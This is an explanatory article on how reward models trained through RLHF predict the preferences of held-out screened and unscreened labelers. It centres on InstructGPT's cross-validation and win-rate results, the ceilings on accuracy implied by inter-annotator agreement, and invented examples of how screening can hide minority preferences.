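# Reward model accuracy on held-out and unscreened labelers: what it shows about annotator calibration

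## Reward models, labeler screening and what a held-out labeler is

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that scores how good the response is. Chatbot developers build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers, or annotators, compare responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses that score well. Labelers are usually paid contractors, and sometimes there are only a few dozen of them.

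The finished chatbot serves many people who never labeled anything. A natural check is therefore to collect comparisons from someone whose data was not used in training, and count how often the reward model gives a higher score to the response that person preferred. The best-known case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

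When a reward model accurately predicts a new labeler's preferences, the meaning of that result depends on how the labeler was chosen. Research teams often hire labelers who agreed with the researchers on a trial task. A new labeler who passed the same trial was therefore selected to resemble the training labelers, while one who never took it may or may not resemble them. The term "held-out labeler" covers both cases, which causes a good deal of confusion.

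### From comparisons to scores

A labeler sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. (Some interfaces ask for a ranking instead; a ranking of four responses contains six pairs.) Nobody supplies a score. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of y. Then

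P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain inflation to a ten-year-old", and the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

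To train the model, developers compute a loss for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. This raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, with a larger adjustment when the model gave that choice a low probability. The scores come from a neural network that reads the text, so the adjustments carry over to responses that no labeler has seen. The network is typically a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

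Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. Adding ten to both responses' scores leaves the prediction at 73%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this as a limit on what comparisons can identify, which is only relative rewards.

The formula also has no term for the labeler, only for the prompt and the two responses. Liu and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If 73 of 100 labelers choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether every labeler wavers and would pick A roughly three times in four, or 73 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) likens the usual practice to positing a single user whose preferences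 are the population's average. In practice, that population consists of the people who did the labeling.

### Accuracy, agreement, screening and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeler preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. A score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 3. Because raw scores mean little, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, along with some other checks.

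Inter-annotator agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labelers choose the same response. In the example with 73 votes for A and 27 for B, a reward model that scores A higher matches 73% of the labelers, but two labelers drawn at random agree only about 61% of the time (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared). A model that always picks the majority's choice can therefore match people more often than they match each other. An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the agreement figure, because 70% would be poor on comparisons where labelers nearly always agree but respectable where they often split.

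Screening means selecting labelers with a test before data collection starts. Typically the researchers label a batch of comparisons themselves, candidates label the same batch, and the researchers hire those whose choices match often enough. For InstructGPT the soft cutoff was 75% agreement. Similar checks often continue after hiring. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring against an expert's labels as the industry's main method of quality control, but explains that it fits preference data badly. Unlike image labeling, a preference task usually has no true label, because two annotators may legitimately prefer different responses.

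So a low match with the researchers can have quite different causes. Take one candidate who works carefully but holds a different view on 30% of the trial items. That candidate scores 70%. Take another who shares every one of the researchers' views but gets tired and flips a coin on 60% of the items. That candidate also scores 70%, on average: 40% from the careful answers and half of the remaining 60% by luck. A cutoff of 75% turns both away. The first rejection removes a point of view from the data and the second removes noise, and the score alone cannot separate them. (Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking annotators for self-consistency, which should catch the coin-flipper and leave the dissenter alone.)

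Annotator calibration is how closely a labeler's judgments match the researchers' judgments. Screening selects for it, and instructions, feedback and discussion improve it after labelers start work. *Cheems* (2025), a paper on building Chinese reward models, describes a thorough version of this process. Two annotators label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss their disagreements and resolve them using the written guidelines "rather than personal judgment". They escalate any disputes that remain, ultimately to the algorithm developers. After a few months of this, a labeler's choices presumably depend heavily on the guidelines.

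Annotator calibration is unrelated to the more common meaning of "calibration" in machine learning. In the common sense, a reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often labelers choose each response. For example, among pairs where the model gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, labelers pick that response about 73% of the time. A model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense for labelers whose taste the researchers do not share.

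### Four sets of judgments to test on

The idea of testing on new annotators predates RLHF for chatbots. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, recommended that different people write the training and test sets of language-understanding datasets. When labelers are screened, "different people" is not specific enough, because it doesn't say whether the new people passed the screen. A team can measure pairwise accuracy on four sets of judgments.

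| Whose judgments | Gave training data? | Relation to the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Training labelers, on new comparisons | Yes | Passed it |
| Held-out screened labelers | No | Passed it |
| Unscreened labelers | No | Never took it |
| The researchers | No | Set it |

New comparisons by the training labelers test whether the reward model learned something general about their choices or only memorized the pairs in its training data. This is the standard held-out test in machine learning, using new items but the same labelers.

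Testing a reward model on held-out screened labelers shows whether it has learned the quirks of individual labelers. The usual procedure is to divide the labelers into groups, train on all groups but one, measure accuracy on the group left out, and repeat for each group. If accuracy is lower on the held-out group than on new choices by the training labelers, the model learned habits peculiar to individuals. If accuracy is about the same, the model learned something the screened labelers share. The test can't show where that shared part came from, because every labeler passed the same screening.

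Testing a reward model on unscreened labelers removes the effect of screening, but these labelers often still resemble the screened ones because they have the same vendor, similar pay and the same instructions. They may also include more people who label carelessly, which lowers the accuracy of any reward model, even one that learned widely shared preferences. A drop in accuracy on this group is easier to interpret if the team also reports how well these labelers agree with one another.

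Only the researchers' own judgments directly measure calibration to the researchers. The other three sets measure consistency among labelers. Suppose the labelers all prefer long answers, the researchers prefer short ones, and the trial items did not vary in length. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. It then predicts the choices of the training labelers, the held-out screened labelers and, if the taste is common enough, the unscreened labelers, so only a comparison with the researchers' judgments would reveal the problem.

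Screening selects labelers who matched the researchers on the trial, but this only loosely limits how often the reward model matches the researchers. Suppose a labeler matches the researchers on 75% of comparisons, and the model matches the labeler on 70%. The model could then match the researchers on anywhere from 45% to 95% of comparisons. The figure is 45% if the model and the researchers never disagree with the labeler on the same comparison, and 95% if the model disagrees with the labeler everywhere the researchers do. If the disagreements are independent, it is 60%. Finding the actual figure requires scoring the model on the researchers' own choices.

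In research on personalized models, Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalization, predicting new choices by people in the training data, from inter-user generalization, predicting choices by people outside it. Strictly, their inter-user definition averages over the whole population of interest, including the raters in the training data, but this makes little difference in a large population, where nearly everyone is outside that data. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, make nearly the same distinction between "seen accuracy" and "unseen accuracy".

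*PAL* is an annotator-specific reward model, with shared parameters plus a few parameters or inputs for each person. An "unseen" user is one who was absent from training, but the model normally uses some of that user's own choices to set their individual parameters or inputs before predicting the rest. Neither "unseen" nor "inter-user generalization" indicates whether the user took a screening test, so inter-user generalization covers both screened and unscreened held-out labelers.

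### Why a reward model might predict new people well

If a reward model is nearly as accurate on new labelers as on the training labelers, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

People may want much the same things from a chatbot, namely answers that are relevant, accurate and readable. If these qualities decide most comparisons, a few dozen labelers are a fair sample of everyone, and screening mostly removes careless labelers. The reward model's accuracy should then hold when the vendor, country or instructions change, and for people who were never screened.

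Alternatively, the held-out labelers may have passed through the same filters as the training labelers. Screening is one such filter, but the hiring channel and the instructions can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the people who gave them and the setting of a paid job influenced their labelers' preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, suspect that one of their two vendors may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also consider that the two vendors' prompts may have differed in difficulty. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and argues that a narrow or opaque choice of respondents may amplify bias in models trained on the data.

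Unscreened labelers usually read the same instructions as screened ones. Chen and colleagues argue that rigid rubrics "wash away heterogeneity" in preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose annotators were told to rely solely on their own opinion, and notes that preference collection often uses an external rubric instead. If shared filters explain good generalization, accuracy should fall as the filters change. A test that removes the screening but keeps the vendor and the rubric would then measure only part of that fall.

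The remaining possibility is that few of the comparisons are contested. A comparison is contested when groups of people systematically prefer opposite responses, such as two answers to a political question that lean different ways. If two groups agree on 95 of 100 comparisons, a reward model that always sides with the first group is only five percentage points less accurate for the second, even though it gets all five disputed comparisons wrong for that group.

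Data cleaning can reduce those five further. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per sample on a scale from −3 to 3 and kept the three that agreed most. If even those differed by more than two points, they discarded the sample, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it can also remove contested items. A test set built that way would show high accuracy for almost anyone, screened or not, and that accuracy would fall if the disputed comparisons were restored.

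## What InstructGPT measured on held-out and unscreened labelers

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT in two ways with labelers who hadn't supplied its training data. They measured how accurately reward models predicted the preferences of labelers who had passed the screening test but whose data was left out of training. They also hired people who had never taken the test to judge the finished InstructGPT models. The main text, the appendices and OpenAI's announcement don't report a reward model's accuracy on unscreened labelers, which would have been the most direct check on whether the reward model had learned widely shared preferences or only those the screening selected for.

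### Who passed the screen

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and some touched on controversial subjects. The researchers therefore wanted labelers who would recognize harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They assessed candidates on four criteria.

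| Criterion | What the candidate did | Standard | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive speech | Marked which prompts and responses were sensitive | The researchers' own labels | 75% agreement |
| Ranking | Ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality | The researchers' own labels | 75% agreement |
| Writing demonstrations | Wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | The researchers' ratings, from 1 to 7 | Average of 6 |
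| Self-assessed coverage | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | The candidate's own answer | None |

Sensitive speech meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental text as well as toxic, sexual or violent text. The researchers could not legally select by demographics, so they asked about cultural groups instead. Because answers to that question are subjective, they made the final selection by judgment, using anonymized data. They don't report how many people applied or how many fell short, so readers can't tell how much the screen narrowed the pool.

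The flagging, ranking and demonstration-writing tasks all favor candidates who judge as the researchers do. The flagging and demonstration tasks also use sensitive material, on which people from different backgrounds are most likely to disagree. A candidate who did not flag a political joke that the researchers had flagged would score lower on agreement. Screening like this probably makes labelers' judgments more alike on sensitive prompts than on ordinary ones, such as recipes or summaries.

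After hiring the labelers, the researchers continued to calibrate them through training, detailed instructions for each task and answers to questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly because close contact is easier with a few people working full-time.

The only information about these labelers' backgrounds comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them, roughly half the team, answered. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. With 19 answers, each person accounts for about five percentage points. There is no separate survey of the unscreened labelers, so nobody can compare the two groups by age, nationality or education.

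### Reward model accuracy on screened labelers

For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers dropped any ties. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced several hundred thousand comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together made the model much more accurate.

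To test whether the reward models generalized to new labelers, the InstructGPT researchers split labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They then used cross-validation, training on four groups and testing on the one left out, for each group in turn. The reward models had six billion parameters, and they repeated the training with three random seeds (starting points).

The reward models matched 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by the held-out group. The appendix calls both figures validation accuracies, so the higher one presumably comes from comparisons the models had not trained on. The difference of 2.8 percentage points is larger than the margins of error, so the models did learn some habits of individual labelers. These habits account for little of the models' accuracy, because about seven eighths of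 their advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, remained on the held-out group.

The rotation makes this comparison reasonably fair. Each group is held out once and helps train the other four models, so a group with unusually difficult prompts should lower both averages. Both figures come from the same reward models, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. However, if each labeler's prompts resemble each other, perhaps because they came from the same customer or the same month of the project, then new comparisons by the training labelers are slightly easier to predict regardless of their taste, and the 2.8 points would overstate the effect of changing the labelers. The test is also small, with an average of about eight labelers per group.

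The appendix reverses the two figures. Ouyang and colleagues there give the "inter- and intra-group" accuracies as 72.4% and 69.6% "respectively", which would mean that the reward models predicted new labelers' preferences better than those of the labelers they were trained on. This is almost certainly a slip, because in the main text the researchers specify which figure belongs to which labelers and describe the change as a small decrease. They would surely also have commented if the models had predicted new labelers better.

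Ouyang and colleagues did not correct the error in the NeurIPS version. They cut the experiment from the main text, and the sentence in the appendix keeps the labels in the same order. Anyone who reads only that version will get the figures reversed.

The appendix better describes what the experiment showed. The researchers conclude there that the reward models generalize well to labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". All of these labelers had passed the same screen, read the same instructions and had access to the same chat room.

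### What the unscreened labelers judged

The unscreened labelers came from the same two vendors and supplied no training data. The researchers describe this as an initial study of how well the model generalizes to other people's preferences. They don't report how many unscreened labelers they hired.

These labelers compared the outputs of finished models. The researchers measured each model's win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its output to that of a fixed baseline. The baseline was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, trained on responses written by labelers. The researchers charted win rates separately for the training labelers and the unscreened labelers, and found that the unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 "at about the same rate" as the training labelers. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model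 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The paper's text doesn't give matching percentages for the unscreened labelers.

Two groups can have the same win rate and still disagree about many comparisons. Suppose each group prefers InstructGPT on 85 of 100 prompts and GPT-3 on the other 15. If the two sets of 15 don't overlap, the groups disagree on 30 prompts. If both win rates were 60%, the groups could disagree on as many as 80. Real groups would rarely be that opposed, but a win rate still can't substitute for accuracy, which depends on whether preferences match on each comparison.

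The comparisons also differ in difficulty. GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, and almost anyone would mark it down for that. The reward model mostly compares responses closer in quality, because most of its training comparisons came from models already trained on the labelers' demonstrations. People who agree that an answer should follow the instruction may still disagree about which of two competent answers is better.

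The win rates still provide indirect evidence about the reward model, because InstructGPT's final training stage trained it to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. If the reward model had learned preferences specific to the training labelers, InstructGPT's outputs should have come to reflect them, and other labelers should have liked those outputs less than the training labelers did. The researchers saw no such difference, which is evidence against severe overfitting.

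A milder problem could easily have gone unnoticed, because part of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 comes from the demonstrations rather than the reward model. In the final stage of training, the researchers also penalized the model for straying from the demonstration-trained version, which limits how much the reward model's quirks can affect the outputs. Comparing InstructGPT with a demonstration-trained model of the same size would come closer to isolating the reward model's contribution. The researchers used one such model as the baseline in their chart, but they based their conclusion about held-out labelers on the much larger gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3.

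The table lists the InstructGPT measurements and the labelers each one covers. In the cross-validation, the same people take turns as training labelers and held-out screened labelers, so both groups share the figures in the last two rows.

| Measurement | Training labelers | Held-out screened labelers | Unscreened labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 72.4 ± 0.4% | 69.6 ± 0.9% | Not reported |
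| Agreement with one another | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Same people | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Preference for the largest InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | Same people | "About the same rate", no figure |

The paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on unscreened labelers, though the researchers could probably have calculated it easily. These labelers had compared outputs from several models, so the researchers could have scored the same outputs with the reward model and counted the matches. The paper also doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on the researchers' own rankings, some of which they had produced for the screening test. It therefore directly measures only how closely the reward model matched people the researchers had selected, not the researchers themselves.

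The gap is easy to miss because the researchers call both groups "held-out". One passage in the longer preprint gives the win rates of the unscreened labelers, then presents the cross-validation as "further evidence". A reader could reasonably take 69.6% to be the accuracy on people who never took the test. OpenAI's blog post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also puts the two experiments side by side, under the heading "Generalizing to broader preferences". It states in a footnote that the labelers in the win-rate experiment had not been screened.

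### Why the unscreened labelers agreed with each other more

The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened ones 72.6%, a difference well outside the margins of error. Screening for agreement with the researchers might be expected to have the opposite effect. The screen may have done nothing to make labelers more alike. If so, the unscreened labelers would be just as predictable as the screened ones, and the missing accuracy figure would matter less.

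That reading depends on the two figures coming from equally hard comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues don't say which comparisons they used. The unscreened labelers took part only in evaluations, where the outputs came from models of very different quality. If the training labelers' figure includes comparisons collected for training, many of those were between similar responses from similar models. A modest difference in the mix of easy and close comparisons could explain the whole gap. For example, if any two labelers agree on 95% of easy comparisons and 65% of close ones, they will agree 72.5% of the time when a quarter of the comparisons are easy and 77% of the time when two fifths are.

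Changes to the instructions could have the same effect. The researchers revised them throughout the project as they gave feedback, fixed confusing passages and got a clearer idea of what they wanted to measure. Two training labelers who judged the same prompt months apart might have followed different rules. The unscreened labelers, who only did evaluation, probably saw fewer versions.

The screen may also have increased disagreement. The researchers used the question about cultural groups to find a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content across many areas, and a team chosen for breadth may well disagree more. The labeling interface also encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, and the researchers don't explain how they counted ties when calculating agreement.

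Even a fair comparison of the two figures would not show how often an unscreened labeler agrees with a screened one, which matters most here. Labelers could agree with others in their own group even if the two groups' preferences differ. A difference in difficulty would also make any accuracy figure harder to interpret, since an accuracy of, say, 74% on the unscreened labelers might mean only that their comparisons were easier.

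To fix both problems, researchers could ask screened and unscreened labelers to judge the same comparisons under the same instructions, then report the reward model's accuracy on each group and the agreement within and between the groups.

### Instructions, vendors and prompts as filters

The screening test is the only difference the researchers mention between the two groups of labelers. The unscreened labelers came from the same vendors and presumably followed the same evaluation instructions, which are detailed enough to settle many comparisons on their own. For example, labelers should mark down long or rambling answers and answers that don't challenge a false premise. In most cases they should put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The exception is when one output is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such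 as medical or legal advice. Two people with different tastes could follow these rules and make the same choices.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning candor about uncertainty, which led labelers to favor hedged answers and the reward model to learn this preference. An unscreened labeler given the same instruction would probably favor hedged answers too. The reward model would then predict that labeler's choices correctly, but the shared preference would have come from the researchers' instruction.

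The instructions also changed between training and evaluation. The researchers asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those were what they really cared about. The effect is clearest on a prompt such as how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT responded with several suggestions, and the researchers attribute answers like this to the priority on helpfulness in the training data. A labeler following the training instructions should prefer the more useful set of tips, even though the evaluation instructions favor the less harmful answer.

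This change does not undermine the comparison of win rates if both groups evaluated under the same rules, but it complicates calculating the missing accuracy figure from the unscreened labelers' existing data. Low accuracy could reflect different preferences among unscreened labelers or the change in rules since the reward model was trained. To tell these apart, the researchers would also need the reward model's accuracy on the training labelers' evaluation choices. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would then estimate the effect of the screen.

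Perhaps few of the comparisons were contentious. Labelers tagged 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content, 6.9% as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment, though they did not tag every prompt for every category. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate some text, such as a story or an advertisement. There is less reason to expect whole groups to disagree with each other about stories, even though people's tastes differ.

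A rough calculation shows how little the contested prompts affect the average. Suppose a population reverses the training labelers' preferences on every prompt asking for opinions and shares them on all other prompts. If each prompt counts equally and the reward model is equally accurate on all kinds of prompt, its accuracy for this population would fall from 72.4% to 27.6% on the opinion prompts, but by only about 3.5 points overall, to 69%. That is barely below the 69.6% the researchers measured on held-out screened labelers. There is no reason to think the held-out labelers reversed their colleagues' opinions, since the screen makes that especially unlikely. But a similar average on unscreened labelers would be compatible with their disagreeing completely with the training labelers on the opinion prompts, where disagreement matters most.

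Breaking the accuracy down by type of prompt and having several people judge each comparison would both help explain why the reward model disagrees with held-out labelers. To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so when the model and a labeler disagree, there is usually no way to tell whether the model was wrong, the labeler was careless or people in general are divided.

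### The claim and the caveats

From the two experiments, Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote "solely" instead of "simply". Taken literally, the claim is modest, and the evidence supports it. The small drop in the cross-validation shows that the reward models learned more than individual labelers' quirks, and the win rates show that people who never took the screening test also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. In the conference version, the cross-validation appears only in the appendix, and the same sentence is based on the win rates alone.

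The researchers write that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do. They say the model follows the preferences of the labelers, who disagree with each other on about 27% of comparisons; of the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about borderline cases; and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks. New labelers can't reveal this bias if they judge prompts from the same source.

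"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes its labelers as "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. When labelers disagree, according to the paper, a single model is unlikely to suit all of them, and following the average preference may be undesirable. For example, when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the views of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. A reward model that predicted the majority's preferences on such text would still score well on held-out labelers if most of them belonged to the majority.

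Some of these caveats are harder to find in the conference version. Ouyang and colleagues moved the discussion of whose preferences the model follows to an appendix, and their shortened limitations section no longer mentions that most comparisons had a single labeler. They kept the statement that the labelers are unrepresentative.

Ouyang and colleagues say they aimed to show that the method can align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. The 69.6% accuracy on held-out screened labelers is good evidence for that, since those labelers belong to the group. For people outside the group, the only evidence is win rates based on the judgments of an unstated number of contractors from the same two vendors.

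## What theory says a labeler-generalization test can detect

InstructGPT's reward models matched held-out screened labelers 69.6% of the time, and the screened labelers matched one another 72.6% of the time. An agreement rate gives only a wide range for the highest possible accuracy, so these figures don't show that the models had almost reached it. Even a reward model with the highest possible accuracy can be badly wrong about a minority of labelers. A few small probability models, most simple enough to check by hand, show what a test on new labelers can detect and how many labelers it needs.

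### The highest accuracy that agreement allows

Take a single comparison, and write m for the share of the labeler pool that would choose the more popular response. A standard reward model has no information about who is choosing, so it does best by scoring the popular response higher. It then matches a randomly drawn labeler with probability m. Two labelers drawn independently agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one, so their agreement rate is

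a = m² + (1 − m)²

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2m − 1)², which gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

If every comparison split the labeler pool in the same proportion, the best possible accuracy overall would be (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the agreement rate between labelers. At an agreement rate of 72.6%, the best accuracy is 83.6%.

Labelers split more evenly on some comparisons than on others, and this variation lowers the ceiling on model accuracy. The square root curve flattens as it rises, so the average of the square roots is less than the square root of the average. The ceiling can't fall below the agreement rate, though. If m is the majority's share on a comparison, two labelers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Since 1 − m is never larger than m, this is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. The ceiling is lowest when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split. If 45.2%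 are unanimous and 54.8% are evenly split, labelers agree 72.6% of the time, and no model can exceed 72.6% accuracy.

Averaged over all comparisons, then,

a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

For InstructGPT's screened labelers, the accuracy ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%, so the reward models are between 3 and 14 points below it. For the unscreened labelers, who agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, the ceiling is between 77.3% and 86.9%. These ranges overlap, so the higher agreement among unscreened labelers doesn't establish that a model could predict them better.

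A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labelers agree with each other, because agreement includes the noise of two labelers and accuracy includes the noise of only one. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue against the common belief that agreement is the ceiling.

The derivation assumes that there are no ties and that the two labelers judge independently, without discussing the comparison first. It also assumes that they come from the same pool as the labelers in the accuracy test and judge the same mix of easy and hard comparisons, which may not hold for InstructGPT's figures. The model must have no information about who is choosing, because a model that adapts to each person can exceed the ceiling. Finally, the test must use individual labelers' choices. If every comparison split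 labelers 83.6% to 16.4% and the researchers tested against the majority vote of three labelers, the ceiling would rise from 83.6% to 92.8%.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, stresses that a predictability ceiling estimated from human label variation applies only to one population of annotators working under one set of guidelines. The ceiling for screened labelers therefore can't be used to infer the ceiling for other labelers.

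Inoshita also shows how hard it is to replace the range with a single number. Collecting a few labels per item and averaging the majority's share overstates the ceiling. Three labelers choosing between two responses always produce a majority of at least two to one, so even if the whole pool is evenly split, the average majority share is 75%. On GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled for emotion by about 3.4 annotators each, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest achievable error ran from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could appear to have reached the limit under one method but be far from it under another.

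Pairwise agreement avoids this bias, since two labels per comparison are enough to estimate it fairly, but it yields only a range. A third label per comparison doesn't narrow the range, because the rate at which all three labelers agree is always (3a − 1)/2 and so gives no information beyond a. A fourth label does narrow it, because the rate of four-way agreement also depends on how unevenly disagreement is spread across comparisons.

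*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a bound on labelers' accuracy that is easy to confuse with a bound on the model's. If one annotator's being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, annotators' average accuracy against a hidden true label is at most the square root of their mean agreement. For a large group with 72.6% agreement, that limit is about 85%. The bound assumes that each item has a correct answer, which preference comparisons usually lack.

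None of these calculations can distinguish firm disagreement from indifference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators produce some labels with no underlying preference, and others with weak preferences that depend on how the task is set up. The distinction matters because when two groups firmly disagree, whichever response the model favors goes against one group's views, while an error on a comparison where annotators have no firm preference goes against no one's.

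### How a screen can hide a minority

In an invented example, 70% of people are type A and 30% are type B. The two types prefer the same response on 80% of comparisons and opposite responses on the other 20%, the contested items. Each person follows their own preference 90% of the time when labeling. The researchers are type A, but they have discussed their labels carefully enough that these always reflect type A's preferences.

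The researchers screen candidates on 100 comparisons, 80 shared and 20 contested, and hire those who match at least 75. Type A candidates match 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so nearly all pass. Type B candidates average 74 matches, 72 on the shared comparisons and 2 on the contested ones, which is just below the cutoff, so 44% of them pass by chance. Screening therefore reduces type B's share from 30% of candidates to 16% of those hired.

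Type A labelers are now a large majority, so a reward model trained on the pool predicts their choice on every contested item. If it learns type A's preferences perfectly, it matches type A labelers 90% of the time and type B labelers 74%.

| Labelers | Type B share | All comparisons | Shared items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 16% | 87.4% | 90% | 77.2% |
| Unscreened | 30% | 85.2% | 90% | 66% |
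| Type B only | 100% | 74% | 90% | 10% |

The screen removed more than half of the type B candidates, yet accuracy is only 2.2 points lower on unscreened labelers (85.2%) than on screened ones (87.4%). A research team with these results would probably report that its model generalizes well. It does on average, but for three people in ten it is wrong on nine out of ten contested items.

Most unscreened labelers side with type A on contested items, so a model that makes the same predictions for every labeler can't exceed 85.2% accuracy. The model has also already reached that limit, so better training or more data would not help. Agreement rates would also give little reason to suspect a problem, since two screened labelers agree 78.6% of the time and two unscreened ones 76.6%.

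The size of the effect depends heavily on the cutoff and at least as much on the choice of trial items. With a cutoff of 80 instead of 75, only about 3% of type B candidates pass, while more than 99% of type A candidates still do. If half of the trial items were contested, a type B candidate would match about 50 out of 100 and would have almost no chance at either cutoff. Calculating how strict InstructGPT's screen was on dissenters would require knowing what share of its trial items were contested.

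### Carelessness can produce the same averages

A reward model can score lower on unscreened labelers because they answer less carefully, even if they have the same preferences as screened labelers. Suppose everyone shares type A's preferences, but unscreened labelers answer at random 12% of the time. The model matches 90% of their careful answers and half of their random ones, so its accuracy is 0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 50%, or 85.2%. If screened labelers answer at random 6.4% of the time, the model's accuracy on them is 87.4%. Both averages match those in the two-type example, although here the two groups' preferences don't differ.

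Liu, Wang and colleagues use a formula to show why a labeler's agreement rate with an expert can't separate effort from taste. If η is the share of comparisons that the labeler considers carefully instead of flipping a coin, and c measures how closely those careful judgments align with the expert's, the expected agreement rate is (1 + cη)/2. Only the product cη appears, so halving c lowers the rate exactly as much as halving η.

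Breaking accuracy down by item or by labeler can help distinguish type B labelers from uniform inattention. If type B labelers exist, the whole shortfall is on the contested fifth of the comparisons, where accuracy on unscreened labelers is 66% instead of 90%. Under uniform inattention, accuracy is 85.2% on both the contested comparisons and the rest. Individual labelers' scores cluster around 90% and 74% if there are two types, but around 85.2% if everyone is equally inattentive.

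The breakdown by labeler can mislead when inattention is concentrated in a minority of labelers. If 30% of labelers answer at random 40% of the time and the rest always pay attention, 12% of all answers are still random, and individual scores again cluster around 90% and 74%. Researchers then need both breakdowns.

| Measure on unscreened labelers | 30% are type B | Everyone answers at random 12% of the time | 30% answer at random 40% of the time |
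|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all comparisons | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy on the fifth where A and B differ | 66% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy on individual labelers | 90% or 74% | 85.2% | 90% or 74% |
| Accuracy on low scorers, same fifth | 10% | No separate group | 74% |
| Agreement between two low scorers | 82% | No separate group | 62% |

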